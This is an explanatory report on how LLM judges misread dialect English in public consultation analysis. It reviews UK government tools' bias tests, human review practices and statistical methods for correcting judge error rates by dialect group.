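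Separate requests avoid the side-by-side problem, because each request to the judge contains only one version. A program compares the results and passes any response where they differ to a person. Dialect bias then serves as a useful warning, because it shows the team which results change with the dialect.

Suppose a consultation has 500 dialect responses. The judge assigns the wrong theme to 100 of the originals and 60 of the rewrites, and 40 responses get the same wrong theme in both versions.

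| Result | Responses | Goes to a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both versions | 380 | No |
| Wrong only on the original | 60 | Yes |
| Wrong only on the rewrite | 20 | Yes |
| Same mistake on both | 40 | No |

If the reader always finds the right theme, reading 80 responses reduces the errors to 40, which is 20 fewer than with the rewrites alone. Reading 80 rewritten responses at random would have caught only about ten errors, so looking for disagreements doubles the benefit of the same work. However, it does not catch the 40 shared mistakes. Such mistakes could be common if one model both rewrites and judges the responses, because a model that does not know an idiom may guess the same meaning each time. The team can find them only by randomly sampling the responses on which the results agree.

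There could be many more disagreements. At the rates in Wu and colleagues' sentiment test, a person would have to read from 65 to more than 200 of the 500 responses. Running the original text through the model twice, before comparing it with the rewrite, shows how many disagreements occur without any rewriting.

The original and the rewrite can also match on theme even when the rewrite has lost a fact, such as how long ago the 42 was cut. To catch this, the judge would need separate fields for when something happened, how often, and how certain the writer was. A disagreement in one of these fields is especially useful with "been", because it may reveal a sentence that can be read in two ways. The reader should then be free to record it as ambiguous.

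If a team instead sent only the judge's uncertain results to a person, it would miss any response that the judge mislabels with high confidence. It might also send more dialect responses for review even when the label is right. Kondapally and colleagues examined the probabilities behind the scores and found that Llama 3.1 8B could rate the dialect and standard English versions similarly for intelligence while being more confident about the standard English one.

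The person who reviews disagreements between the two results should know the dialect and read the original before seeing either result. Otherwise they may pick the more plausible of two wrong answers. If nobody knows which responses are in dialect, the team can rewrite all of them. Responses already in standard English will be lightly paraphrased, and any whose assigned theme changes are still worth checking.

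### Checking the result against the original

The remaining design sends only the rewrite to the judge and uses the original to check what the judge decided. Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, came closest to testing it. Their system answers questions about how apps and websites use personal data. It has two "agents", meaning language models that work under different prompts:

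1. The dialect agent receives notes on the dialect's grammar, vocabulary and culture, and translates the question into standard American English.
2. The privacy agent reads the translation and a passage from a privacy policy. It decides whether the passage is relevant to the question and gives a reason.
3. The dialect agent compares that decision with the original question and either agrees or explains its objection.
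4. If the dialect agent objects, the privacy agent reads the objection and decides again. The agents go round this loop at most twice.

Deciding whether a passage matches a question is fairly similar to deciding whether a response matches a theme. The main dataset, PrivacyQA, has 1,750 questions about 35 mobile app policies. The researchers used a rule-based program to rewrite the questions in about 50 varieties of English, and reported detailed results for the five non-standard varieties on which the models did worst: rural AAE, Jamaican, Aboriginal, Welsh and south-west England English.

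With GPT-4o-mini, the F1 score for standard English rose from 0.394 to 0.601, and the largest gap between any two varieties fell from 0.093 to 0.025. The table shows these figures alongside the results of simpler methods.

| Method | Standard English | Average of the five dialects | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question as written | 0.394 | 0.324 | 0.093 |
| Question as written, with worked examples | 0.605 | 0.557 | 0.058 |
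| Translation only | 0.532 | 0.528 | 0.005 |
| Translation and check | 0.601 | 0.584 | 0.025 |
| Translation and check, with worked examples | 0.611 | 0.596 | 0.019 |

Most of the improvement cannot come from handling dialect better. The dialect average rose by 0.261, but the standard English score rose by 0.207, about four-fifths as much, even though those questions contained no dialect to translate. The privacy agent's prompt may be part of the cause, since it defines "relevant" and asks for an explanation before the decision. Worked examples alone raised the standard English score to 0.605, slightly higher than the two agents reached without examples. The agents' main advantage was fairness, since the examples left a gap between standard English and dialect scores that was more than twice as large.

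#### What the check adds

Klisura and colleagues also reported scores from before the check, which separate its effect from that of translation. Translation alone brought the five dialects to between 0.527 and 0.529, almost level with standard English at 0.532. The check then raised every score but widened the gap again, to as much as 0.034, with standard English at 0.610 and the dialects between 0.576 and 0.592. The table shows a gap of 0.025 because it uses the main results, in which standard English scored 0.601.

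The check improved results for standard English by 0.078 and for the five dialects by an average of 0.056. The researchers believe it corrects subtle misunderstandings of dialect that a single translation leaves behind, but if that were its main effect, the dialect questions should have gained the most. A simpler explanation is that the privacy agent does better when it receives an objection and can try again, whatever the dialect of the question.

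Another comparison gives the researchers' explanation some support. They removed the dialect notes and told the dialect agent only that it was an expert in English dialects, without naming the dialect it was translating. In this version, which included worked examples, the average score was 0.521 after translation and 0.589 after the check. With the notes, it rose from 0.577 to 0.597. The check added over three times as much without the notes, so it may have repaired some poor translations. But even without the notes, the score for standard English rose more, from 0.518 to 0.614, than the score for AAE, which rose from 0.534 to 0.576.

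The study did not compare the full system with a version in which the checker sees only the translation, so it did not measure what the original wording contributes. It is therefore better evidence for translating and then checking than for keeping the original.

The check also introduced errors. Without worked examples, the dialect agent disagreed with 23% of the privacy agent's answers. Of those disagreements, 63.4% led to a correction and 24.1% replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In 1,000 answers, that would mean about 146 corrections and 55 new mistakes. With examples, disagreements were more frequent, and a larger share led to corrections (72.1%) and a smaller share to new mistakes (18.7%). Yet the F1 gain from the check fell from about 0.06 to 0.03, which seems inconsistent with those improvements, so the counts are best treated as a rough guide.

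A consultation team could be more cautious and send responses with these disagreements to a person, instead of letting the judge change its result. The person might accept most of the corrections and reject the new mistakes. Using a different model for the check would also help, because a model that misunderstood a phrase while rewriting it is likely to misunderstand it again.

The results varied with the model and the task. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two agents cut the largest gap from 0.144 to 0.029. For a small DeepSeek model, they cut it from 0.037 to 0.017, but adding worked examples widened it to 0.073, with rural AAE scoring higher than standard English. On a second dataset, where the model had to extract the exact answer from a website's policy, the check raised GPT-4o-mini's average by only about 0.02.

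The biggest obstacle to applying any of this to a consultation is that a program made every dialect question from a standard one. One of the supposedly AAE questions reads "what information it is access to that collaborators?", which a speaker is unlikely to write. The dialect agent turned it into "What information do the collaborators have access to?", so it was partly undoing mechanical changes. Klisura and colleagues inspected more than 500 translations and found no invented content, but a rewrite can also fail by leaving something out. They acknowledge that the system needs testing on dialect that people have written themselves.

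### What respondents can check

All four designs leave the public body to decide what a response means. Only the writer knows for certain what a sentence like "They been cut the 42" means. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that people should be able to trace an AI system's conclusions back to what they said and contest how it represents them.

Some consultation tools already let participants check the analysis. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a blog post by a consultation specialist, describes a Dutch product called Dembrane. People record their small-group discussions on their phones. The tool transcribes the recordings and identifies themes while the participants are still in the room, so they can challenge and refine its interpretation. The post gives no accuracy figures and does not discuss dialect, but it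 shows that this kind of checking is practical at a live event.

A written consultation could do something similar when a resident submits a response online. The form might then show a message such as: "We understood that the 42 was cut a long time ago and that your mother often waits in the dark. Is that right, and have we missed anything?" The resident could correct either point, and the original would remain the official response. A list of points is better for this than a polished rewrite because the resident can check whether the body has understood, without any suggestion that their English needed fixing.

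For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans about writing tools and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Several described the tools' corrections as hurtful or alienating. One said that autocorrect changed her slang until the message made no sense, and another said of such tools, "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong". Many also valued help with sounding professional, especially in work emails. The group was small, mostly under 35 and mostly university-educated, so the interviews don't show how common each reaction is.

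*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about when they would want a language model to use AAE. Respondents tended to prefer standard English in formal settings, including for a tool that completes their own emails, and were more open to AAE in casual ones such as text messages. Many wanted to be able to switch between the two. A 2025 study by Finch and colleagues, cited by Mire and colleagues, found that AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

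These preferences are compatible with the complaints about correction. Someone may want a public body to write to them in standard English, and may use it in their own formal emails, but still object when software changes their words without asking. Neither study covered a rewrite that only a judge would read. Some people might not mind one if the original remained the official record. Others might want help putting their response into standard English before sending it, and the version they approved would then be the original.

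Some respondents will have switched to standard English before the body receives anything. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which AAE speakers described the frustration of changing how they speak so that a system would understand them. A consultation form could tell people that they may write as they normally do and that officials will keep their exact words. These assurances would not make the judge better at reading dialect, so the body should give them only if it has tested the judge.

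A respondent's approval is useful evidence, but it does not prove that a rewrite is accurate. One of Basoah's participants said that people assume an AI system knows more than they do, so it must be correct. Someone who has often had their English marked as wrong may accept a fluent but inaccurate version, and people in a hurry may click "yes" without reading it. The form can reduce this risk by showing the original first and asking specific questions, such as "When was the 42 cut?" Many people will not answer, and others will have responded by post or anonymously, so the body should count those rewrites as unchecked.

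## How UK government tools check accuracy for different groups

In UK central government, officials do most of the checking of AI analyses. People review part of the software's output, and analysts test whether it is less accurate for some groups of respondents than for others. Unlike the dialect experiments, these tests measure theme mapping itself. But they compare groups such as disabled and non-disabled people, so it is unclear how much a public body can learn from them about accuracy for somebody who writes "It's no shelter at the stop."

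### The Department for Transport's tool

The Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) uses Google's Gemini models. CAT runs them several times to generate themes, with the responses in a different random order each time, and officials check the merged list of themes against a random sample of responses. Several models then separately label each response with the themes it mentions, and CAT assigns a theme only if most of them agree.

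Majority voting corrects occasional mistakes by one model, but not mistakes that most of the models make. Models from the same family may well misread "They been cut the 42" in the same way.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) warns that a model may do worse on responses in "poor English" or with slang, so accuracy could be lower for groups who write that way more often. "Poor English" does not distinguish spelling mistakes from dialect grammar, but the concern applies to both.

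To look for such differences, the department compared CAT's theme assignments with those made by people, using the F1 score. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that are right, and recall is the share of the right themes that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a person assigns the themes "not consulted", "reliability" and "shelters" to the bus passenger's response and the tool finds only the first two, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The department calculated a score for each response and averaged the scores.

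The group comparison used three questions answered by about 1,200 people, which gave 3,612 responses. Three trained crowd workers labelled each response without seeing CAT's answers, and a theme counted as correct if at least two of them chose it. The department then used regression to estimate the difference associated with each characteristic while holding the others constant.

| Group | People | Compared with | Difference in F1 |
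|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 307 | White | +0.03 |
| Mixed or multiple ethnic groups | 202 | White | +0.03 |
| Black or Black British | 270 | White | +0.02 |
| Disabled | 226 | Not disabled | +0.01 |
| Aged 60 and over | 57 | Under 30 | +0.02 |
| English not main language | 129 | English main language | −0.01 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant, and both favoured the minority group. When the department analysed the questions separately and tried other measures of accuracy, it found no consistent pattern. It concluded that it had no evidence of systematic bias but could not rule bias out. Computer Weekly's article *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* misreports this conclusion, saying that the tool was systematically less accurate for some groups.

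The department acknowledges limits in its data. It recruited the respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, which suggests that they had at least basic written English and computer skills. Only seven had no formal qualifications and only 11 were aged 70 or over, too few to analyse either group separately. The test covered only theme mapping, so it could not show whether CAT overlooks themes that matter mainly to one group.

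### Consult and the benefits consultation

The Incubator for AI, the government team that develops Consult, ran a much larger check on a real consultation about health and disability benefits. According to its *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). They saw each response with the themes Consult had assigned, and ticked or unticked themes where they disagreed.

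In the first phase, two people independently reviewed each of 17,000 responses. They chose identical themes for 65% of them, and the average F1 between them was 0.710. In the second phase, one person reviewed each of 70,738 responses and left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of them, with an average F1 of 0.816. An earlier evaluation, *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), gave a score of 0.76 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures but did not compare groups of respondents.

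The DWP evaluation compared groups by one characteristic, whether respondents said they had a health condition or disability.

| Answer | Responses changed by reviewers | Average F1 | Marked "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 27.0% | 0.819 | 4.41% |
| No | 27.6% | 0.815 | 4.39% |
| Prefer not to say | 25.8% | 0.808 | 5.80% |

The Incubator concluded that Consult's performance did not differ with disability status, and the results for "yes" and "no" are very close. This was the most important group to check for a benefits consultation.

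The last column is useful because reviewers chose "None of the above" when a response made a relevant point that was missing from the list of themes. A higher rate for one group would therefore suggest that the list had left out its concerns. A public body could make the same comparison for dialect writers, but it would need a different measure of how much the difference matters. The Incubator used Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, and treated anything below 0.1 as too small to matter in practice. But Cramér's V tends to be low when the affected group is small. If 2% of responses were in dialect and reviewers marked them "None of the above" twice as often as the rest, Cramér's V would be only about 0.03.

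An F1 score also doesn't show whether a tool tends to miss themes or assign wrong ones. DWP's reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult more often missed a theme than assigned a wrong one. CAT did the opposite, with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.71 against labels from people who hadn't seen its answers. A dialect check should report the two kinds of error separately, because missing someone's complaint has different consequences for them than inventing one.

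### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

DWP's reviewers started from Consult's themes, so they may have accepted some that they would not have chosen themselves. The Department for Transport calls this anchoring bias and reports CAT's results separately for tests where people labelled the responses independently (average F1 of 0.75) and tests where they edited CAT's answers (0.93). The tests used different questions and reviewers, so anchoring cannot account for the whole difference.

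Two small comparisons of 50 responses each also suggest that it matters whether people see CAT's answers before giving their own. Both use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On a question from a national transport strategy, researchers who had not seen CAT's answers scored 0.77 with each other and 0.60 with CAT. On a survey of residents in Kharkiv, reviewers who edited CAT's answers scored 0.75 with each other and 0.92 with CAT. However, anchoring does not fully explain CAT's good results, because on the eight questions that crowd workers labelled independently, CAT agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other.

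The same problem affects the claim that Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. Two people who edit the same starting list will often make different changes, so they differ from each other more than either differs from the list. If each left 73% of responses unchanged and their choices were independent, only 53% would be left unchanged by both. The 65% and 73% figures also come from different phases, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes between those phases.

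Consult did less well in an early test, in which people seem to have labelled responses from scratch. DSIT reports that the tool matched a senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, while two other policy advisers matched them 70–73% of the time. The test covered only 200 responses to each of three questions.

Anchoring can hide an accuracy gap between dialect and standard English responses, as well as raise the overall score. Suppose the judge makes mistakes on 10% of standard English responses and 20% of dialect ones. Suppose also that reviewers notice 80% of the mistakes in standard English but only 40% of those in dialect, because they do not know the dialect's grammar and the judge's reading looks plausible. They will then correct 8% of the responses in each group, and the equality check will find no difference.

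Reviewers also work quickly. DWP's reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per response. That is enough time to see that a short comment mentions a bus shelter, but perhaps not to consider whether "been" refers to last week or several years ago.

### Why these groups are a weak guide to dialect

A comparison by ethnicity or age detects dialect bias only if one group contains many more dialect writers than the other. If the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between them is:

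gap between groups = (share using dialect in group A − share in group B) × loss caused by dialect

If 20% of one group and 5% of another write in dialect, and dialect lowers the F1 score by 0.10, the gap between the groups is 0.15 × 0.10, or 0.015. In the CAT evaluation, the standard errors for most groups were 0.01 or 0.02, so a difference generally had to reach about 0.02 to 0.04 to be statistically significant. The test would probably miss the 0.015 gap, even though the 0.10 loss would be serious for the people who write in dialect.

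The question about main language is a poor way to identify dialect speakers, although it seems closer to dialect. Someone who grew up speaking Jamaican or Singapore English may well say that English is their main language, which would put them in the comparison group. For the people the question does identify, the estimated difference of −0.01 has a standard error of 0.02, so the data are compatible with a range from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of 0.03.

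Accuracy for disabled respondents is an even weaker guide to accuracy for people who write in dialect. Some disabilities affect how people write, but that is not the same as using a dialect, and the DWP result combines people with very different conditions. The result is good evidence that Consult was about as accurate for disabled respondents as a whole as for others, but very little evidence of how it handles dialect phrases such as "ain't nobody asked us".

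DSIT says that Consult's list of themes is robust to grammar and spelling errors, which is closer to a claim about dialect. But it tested theme generation on synthetic responses that a model wrote in the voices of invented people. Testing on errors is also a poor substitute for testing on dialect, since dialect caused larger losses than random mistakes in both Yang's reasoning tests and the German bias study.

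The Department for Transport argues that leaving demographic details out of CAT's prompts reduces the risk of bias. The models then can't use a stated age or ethnicity, but the writing itself can still affect their output, as Hofmann and colleagues found. The risk may be greatest in an optional CAT feature that flags responses as irrelevant, incoherent or offensive. Models in the tweet-rating study scored AAE as more incoherent than standard English, and the department's group comparison did not cover this feature.

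### What human review can catch

Human review improves the list of themes. Without it, CAT found 124 (about 75%) of the 165 themes that people had identified in the independent tests. An official who knows the policy can often spot what is missing, and adding one theme before mapping begins can affect thousands of responses.

Whether officials notice a point made mainly in dialect depends on the sample they read. In an example from the Department for Transport, a team with 5,000 responses and 15 expected themes would start with a random sample of 120. This would make them about 95% confident of seeing every theme at least once, assuming each appears in at least 5% of responses. If only 50 of the 5,000 people raise a theme, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. CAT's separate search for rare themes might still find it, but only if the models understand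 the responses. DWP's evaluation had a similar limitation. It found that reviewers' changes moved themes by an average of only half a place in the ranking, but it left out themes found in fewer than 5% of responses.

CAT users may formally review the mapping stage, but the department does not require this because it thinks staff time is better spent on the themes and the final report. That is reasonable if officials want a broad picture. The department's guidance recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" over exact percentages. But making the review optional leaves an individual who writes in dialect with little protection.

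It is also hard to send only doubtful cases to a person. When the department examined the probabilities behind CAT's decisions, the model had assigned a probability close to 1 to its answer every time, including when human reviewers thought the answer was wrong. The confidence intervals that CAT gives for its totals don't account for misreading either. They show how much a total might vary with a different sample of responses, and correcting the total for misreading takes a separate statistical step.

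The *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), from the UK innovation charity Nesta, describes 18 workshops in which 144 members of the public learned about Consult and discussed it. Most were positive about the tool, but many doubted that it could handle regional slang, sarcasm or emotional language. One participant asked, "What slang can it understand? What grammar?" When participants could choose up to three safeguards, 85% included human oversight. Participants also wanted officials to check more responses when the decision was more serious.

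The Incubator replied that it tests Consult on a wide range of consultations so that the tool can handle dialects, slang and sarcasm. This is sensible, but it answers the participant's question only if somebody identifies the dialect responses and reports their results separately. The DWP evaluation, published the following month, does not do this.

### Reading past grammar and spelling

People who label responses also need instructions on unfamiliar English. The Scottish Government's *Fairer Council Tax* describes how researchers analysed 15,628 consultation responses. They first hand-coded a sample of 250 responses to each open question, following a rule to read "beyond grammar and spelling mistakes" and find the main idea, however difficult that was. A second coder reviewed all of the hand coding.

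This rule helps prevent undervaluing, because it gives coders no reason to dismiss a point for awkward writing. It is less reliable against misreading, because a coder can follow it and still treat "The 14 be late" as a mistake for "The 14 is late", losing the habitual meaning. It would be better to tell coders that unfamiliar grammar may carry meaning and that they should ask someone who knows the dialect when they are unsure. The second coder helps only if they read the dialect better than the first or are willing to question the first coder's interpretation.

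The researchers then used the hand-coded responses to train three older language models to label most of the rest. To provide enough examples, another model wrote 100 variations of each coded response, and people checked 10% of them. If those variations replaced dialect with standard English, the trained models would have learned little about how the coders interpreted dialect. The Scottish Government says that language models learn dialects and slang from the web, but its account gives no separate accuracy figure for responses that use them. The researchers checked at least 50 examples of each theme per question and retrained the models if average accuracy was below 70%. Because this was an average, the models could pass even if they often mislabelled a small group's responses.

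### Changes in 2026

Horton (2026), in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, reported in April that the Department for Transport had rolled out CAT after pilots, and that a single consultation can bring in more than 100,000 free-text responses. The published group comparison covers version 1.0. The department had to rewrite and retest its prompts whenever it changed models during development, so a newer model would also need a new group comparison.

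Consult is still at an earlier stage. In September 2026, the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* said the team was testing the tool on a small number of live consultations. The team's *Insights* page, with entries up to June 2026, lists no Consult evaluation after September 2025. The September 2025 evaluation covered a call for evidence on digital inclusion with 800 responses, and found that officials still had to read every response to write the full report.

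The wait before the wider rollout is a good time to add a dialect check. The check could use real consultation responses, as DWP did, and have people label them without seeing the tool's answers, as in the CAT group comparison. Those people should know the dialect. The effect sizes in the CAT evaluation imply that F1 has a standard deviation of about 0.25 across responses. With that much variation, 100 dialect responses would give the average F1 to within about 0.05, and 400 to within about 0.025.

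Reviewers who are already reading thousands of responses could identify those in dialect with little extra work. Consult's review screen could include a box to tick when a response appears to be in dialect. If 2% of the responses in DWP's second phase had been in dialect, reviewers who recognised them all would have found about 1,400, more than enough for a separate sample.

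## Correcting the results for each dialect group

A team can measure the judge's error rates on hand-labelled dialect responses and use those rates to correct the reported figures. This method, called calibration, leaves the judge, its prompt and the responses unchanged.

Dialect-sliced calibration does this separately for each slice, meaning a subset of responses such as those in one dialect. The team draws a random sample from each slice, and people label it without seeing the judge's answers. For a question such as "does this response oppose the plan?", comparing their labels with the judge's gives two rates:

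- Sensitivity is the share of genuine opponents whom the judge labels as opponents. It is the same thing as recall.
- Specificity is the share of everybody else whom the judge correctly leaves out.

The judge's reported figure is a mixture of opponents it caught and other people it counted by mistake:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

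true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to LLM judges and added a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. They tested it on votes in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. The judge's raw figures were biased for all six chatbots, and correcting them using a tenth of the human votes brought the average bias close to zero.

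The denominator of the formula, known as Youden's index, measures how much better the judge is than guessing. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. As it shrinks, any error in the measured rates affects the result more.

### An example with 10,000 responses

Suppose a consultation receives 9,000 responses in standard English and 1,000 in dialect. The judge is equally good in both groups at excluding people who do not oppose the plan, but it misses a larger share of the opponents who write in dialect.

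| | Standard English | Dialect | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really oppose the plan | 40% | 60% | 42% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Judge reports | 39% | 44% | 39.5% |
| Corrected with each slice's own rates | 40% | 60% | 42% |
| Corrected with pooled rates | 41% | 47% | 42% |

For the dialect group, the corrected result is (0.44 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.65, or 60%.

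The judge's uncorrected total is only 2.5 points too low, which would worry few officials, but the comparison between the groups has a much larger error. Dialect writers are 20 points more likely to oppose the plan, and the judge's results show a difference of only five.

Pooling the error rates hardly improves the dialect figure. The pooled sensitivity of 0.87 comes mostly from standard English responses. Using it gives exactly the right total but leaves the dialect figure 13 points too low, so a team that checked only the total would think the correction had worked.

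Correcting two groups with one pooled set of error rates can reverse the comparison between them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had an LLM judge mark two other models' answers to biology questions. One model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge was much worse at marking its answers. The raw marks put that model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that ruled out a tie. The study compared models rather than dialect groups, but the arithmetic is the same for any two groups whose responses a judge classifies with different error rates.

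Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index for each group, along with the difference between the indices and its confidence interval. In the invented consultation, the indices are 0.85 and 0.65. A clear difference is a reason not to use the same error rates for both groups, but doing so can mislead even when there is no clear difference. On maths questions, the two models performed almost equally well and the judge seemed to mark them about equally accurately, yet using shared rates produced a false gap of 8.9 points.

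Teams often apply error rates measured on one group to another without testing whether they carry over. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on 164 pairs of comments on scientific papers and used them to correct figures for 65,704 pairs. The smaller set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, and the paper calls the assumption that the rates carried over "plausible but untested". A public body that applied error rates from standard English to dialect would be making the same kind of assumption, with more reason to doubt it.

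### How many labels a slice needs

The 60% in the table is calculated as if the team knew the judge's sensitivity exactly. If the team estimates it from 100 labelled opponents, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.79, and the corrected share from about 53% to 70%. To find those 100 opponents, people would have to label about 167 of the 1,000 dialect responses.

By then they have also measured opposition directly, because they know what share of the 167 oppose the plan. A better correction uses this information. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's figure for the whole slice and adds the average mistake found in the sample:

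corrected share = judge's share in the slice + (people's share in the sample − judge's share in the sample)

In prediction-powered inference, if people find 60% opposition in the labelled sample and the LLM judge finds 44%, the team adds 16 points to the judge's figure for the whole dialect group. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula in large samples, if the labelled sample is random.

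The standard variance formulas give these approximate margins of error for the invented dialect slice, with the same 167 labels each time:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8 points |
| Hand labels alone | ±7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6 points |
| PPI++ | ±5 points |

The classic formula is therefore less precise than hand labels alone in the group that most needs correcting. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in practice. Their analysis implies that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the formula can improve on hand labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes was accurate enough, though one was on another benchmark.

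Rogan-Gladen is still useful when the labels come from a different set of responses. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate if, for example, opposition was 30% in the labelled set and is 60% now, as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that case. A body could therefore reuse labels from an earlier consultation, but only within the same dialect and for a similar question.

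Published sample sizes can be misleading. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The corrected share in that example is zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. With the same judge and a true share of 50%, their formula requires about 640 labels.

Themes need more labels than a simple question about support, because most themes are less common. If 5% of dialect writers mention bus shelters, a sample of 167 will contain about eight of them, far too few to measure sensitivity. False positives are also a bigger problem. If only 10 of the 1,000 dialect writers raise a theme, a judge with the error rates above will report about 57, and 50 of those will be mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which one item in a thousand belongs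 to a category and a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections wrong.

The formula can produce impossible results when there are very few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity for one catalogue of films was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected shares came out below zero. In a consultation, it is better to report that the sample was too small than to set negative shares to zero, as some researchers do, because ministers would take a zero to mean that nobody raised the theme.

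UK researchers used this kind of correction in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026). They used a model to look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 police incident logs, then adjusted its totals using a sample that people had reviewed. The model had been over-sensitive, and the adjustment lowered the estimate for every type of vulnerability. The intervals around the estimates stayed wide, particularly for the rarer types.

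*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows that averaging the corrections for several small dialect groups gives biased results if the judge's mistakes differ between groups. The paper's alternative uses the other groups to estimate how the judge's scores relate to human labels, then makes the final correction with the group's own labels. It improves on PPI++ only when that relationship is curved. If the judge only answers yes or no, the relationship is always a straight line because there are only two points to connect. The judge would therefore have to give a graded score, such as how strongly a response opposes the plan from 0 to 100.

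Another way to economise is to choose carefully which responses people label. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes how to do this on a fixed budget, including with several groups. But if a dialect group has only a few hundred responses, the simplest solution is for people to read them all. This removes the sampling error and corrects the label on each response as well as the total.

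All these methods assume the human labels are correct. If the labellers and the judge both misread "They been cut the 42" as a recent cut, the judge's sensitivity will look high and the correction will change nothing. The choice of labellers may therefore matter. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that, on one of its three datasets, an LLM disagreed with 38% of the labels given by Black annotators and 23–30% of those given by other ethnic groups. The evidence is weak, however, because none of the study's 21 tests for such differences was significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons.

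### Deciding which responses are in dialect

A team that only wants an accurate overall total does not need to identify anyone's dialect. It can take one random sample of all the responses and apply prediction-powered inference to the whole consultation. It needs dialect labels to report a separate figure for dialect writers, or to find out whether the judge is less accurate on their responses.

The most respectful way to identify dialect speakers is to ask them, with an optional question on the consultation form about the varieties of English they use. However, many people who speak a dialect will have written their response in standard English. Others will skip the question, or will not think of the way they write as a dialect, especially if teachers told them it was wrong.

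Software can label the dialect of every response, but the labels can be crude. The best-known tool for AAE, which Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 by combining tweets with census data, estimates how likely a tweet is to come from a member of a particular ethnic group. To get clear examples, Keswani and Celis (2020), in *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter*, kept only tweets that the tool assigned to AAE or white English with at least 99% probability. That left about 1.2 million of roughly 60 million tweets, or 2%. Such a strict cut-off suits a research dataset, but it would leave most of a consultation unsorted.

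A looser cut-off puts standard English responses in the dialect slice. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the 1,000 dialect responses in the example and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,000 standard English ones. Of the 1,250 responses it flags, 450 will be in standard English. Even with perfect labels for every response, opposition in this slice would be 53% instead of 60%. The 200 dialect responses the detector missed would probably be those with the fewest dialect features, so the slice would also misrepresent how dialect writers express themselves.

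Many responses do not fit cleanly into either group. Somebody may open with two formal paragraphs and finish with "ain't nobody asked us", so it may be better to label the text than the writer. Readers could record whether a response contains a construction known to cause misreading, such as habitual "be" or "it's no shelter", and the team could measure the judge's accuracy on those responses. This links the error rate to a likely cause without making a claim about who the writer is, but a list of known constructions will miss unfamiliar idioms.

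Finding enough dialect responses by reading at random takes a lot of work. If 2% of responses are in dialect, readers would have to read about 8,350 to find 167. They can use a detector to find likely dialect responses, provided that they also check some of the responses it did not flag. The team then has to give each response a weight based on its chance of selection, or the error rates will apply only to the dialect that the detector recognises.

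Guessing ethnicity from dialect is inaccurate and risky. Keswani and Celis point out that African Americans are not the only people who use AAE, and many Black respondents will write in standard English. UK data protection law gives extra protection to personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, which can include inferences. A column marked "Jamaican English" beside people's names could fall under those rules, so a public body should take legal advice before creating one. People who answered questions about a bus route may also object if they find out that officials tried to work out their ethnicity. But public bodies in Britain have a legal duty to consider how their work affects people of different races, and a body that never looks at dialect cannot know whether its software overlooks responses from some groups.

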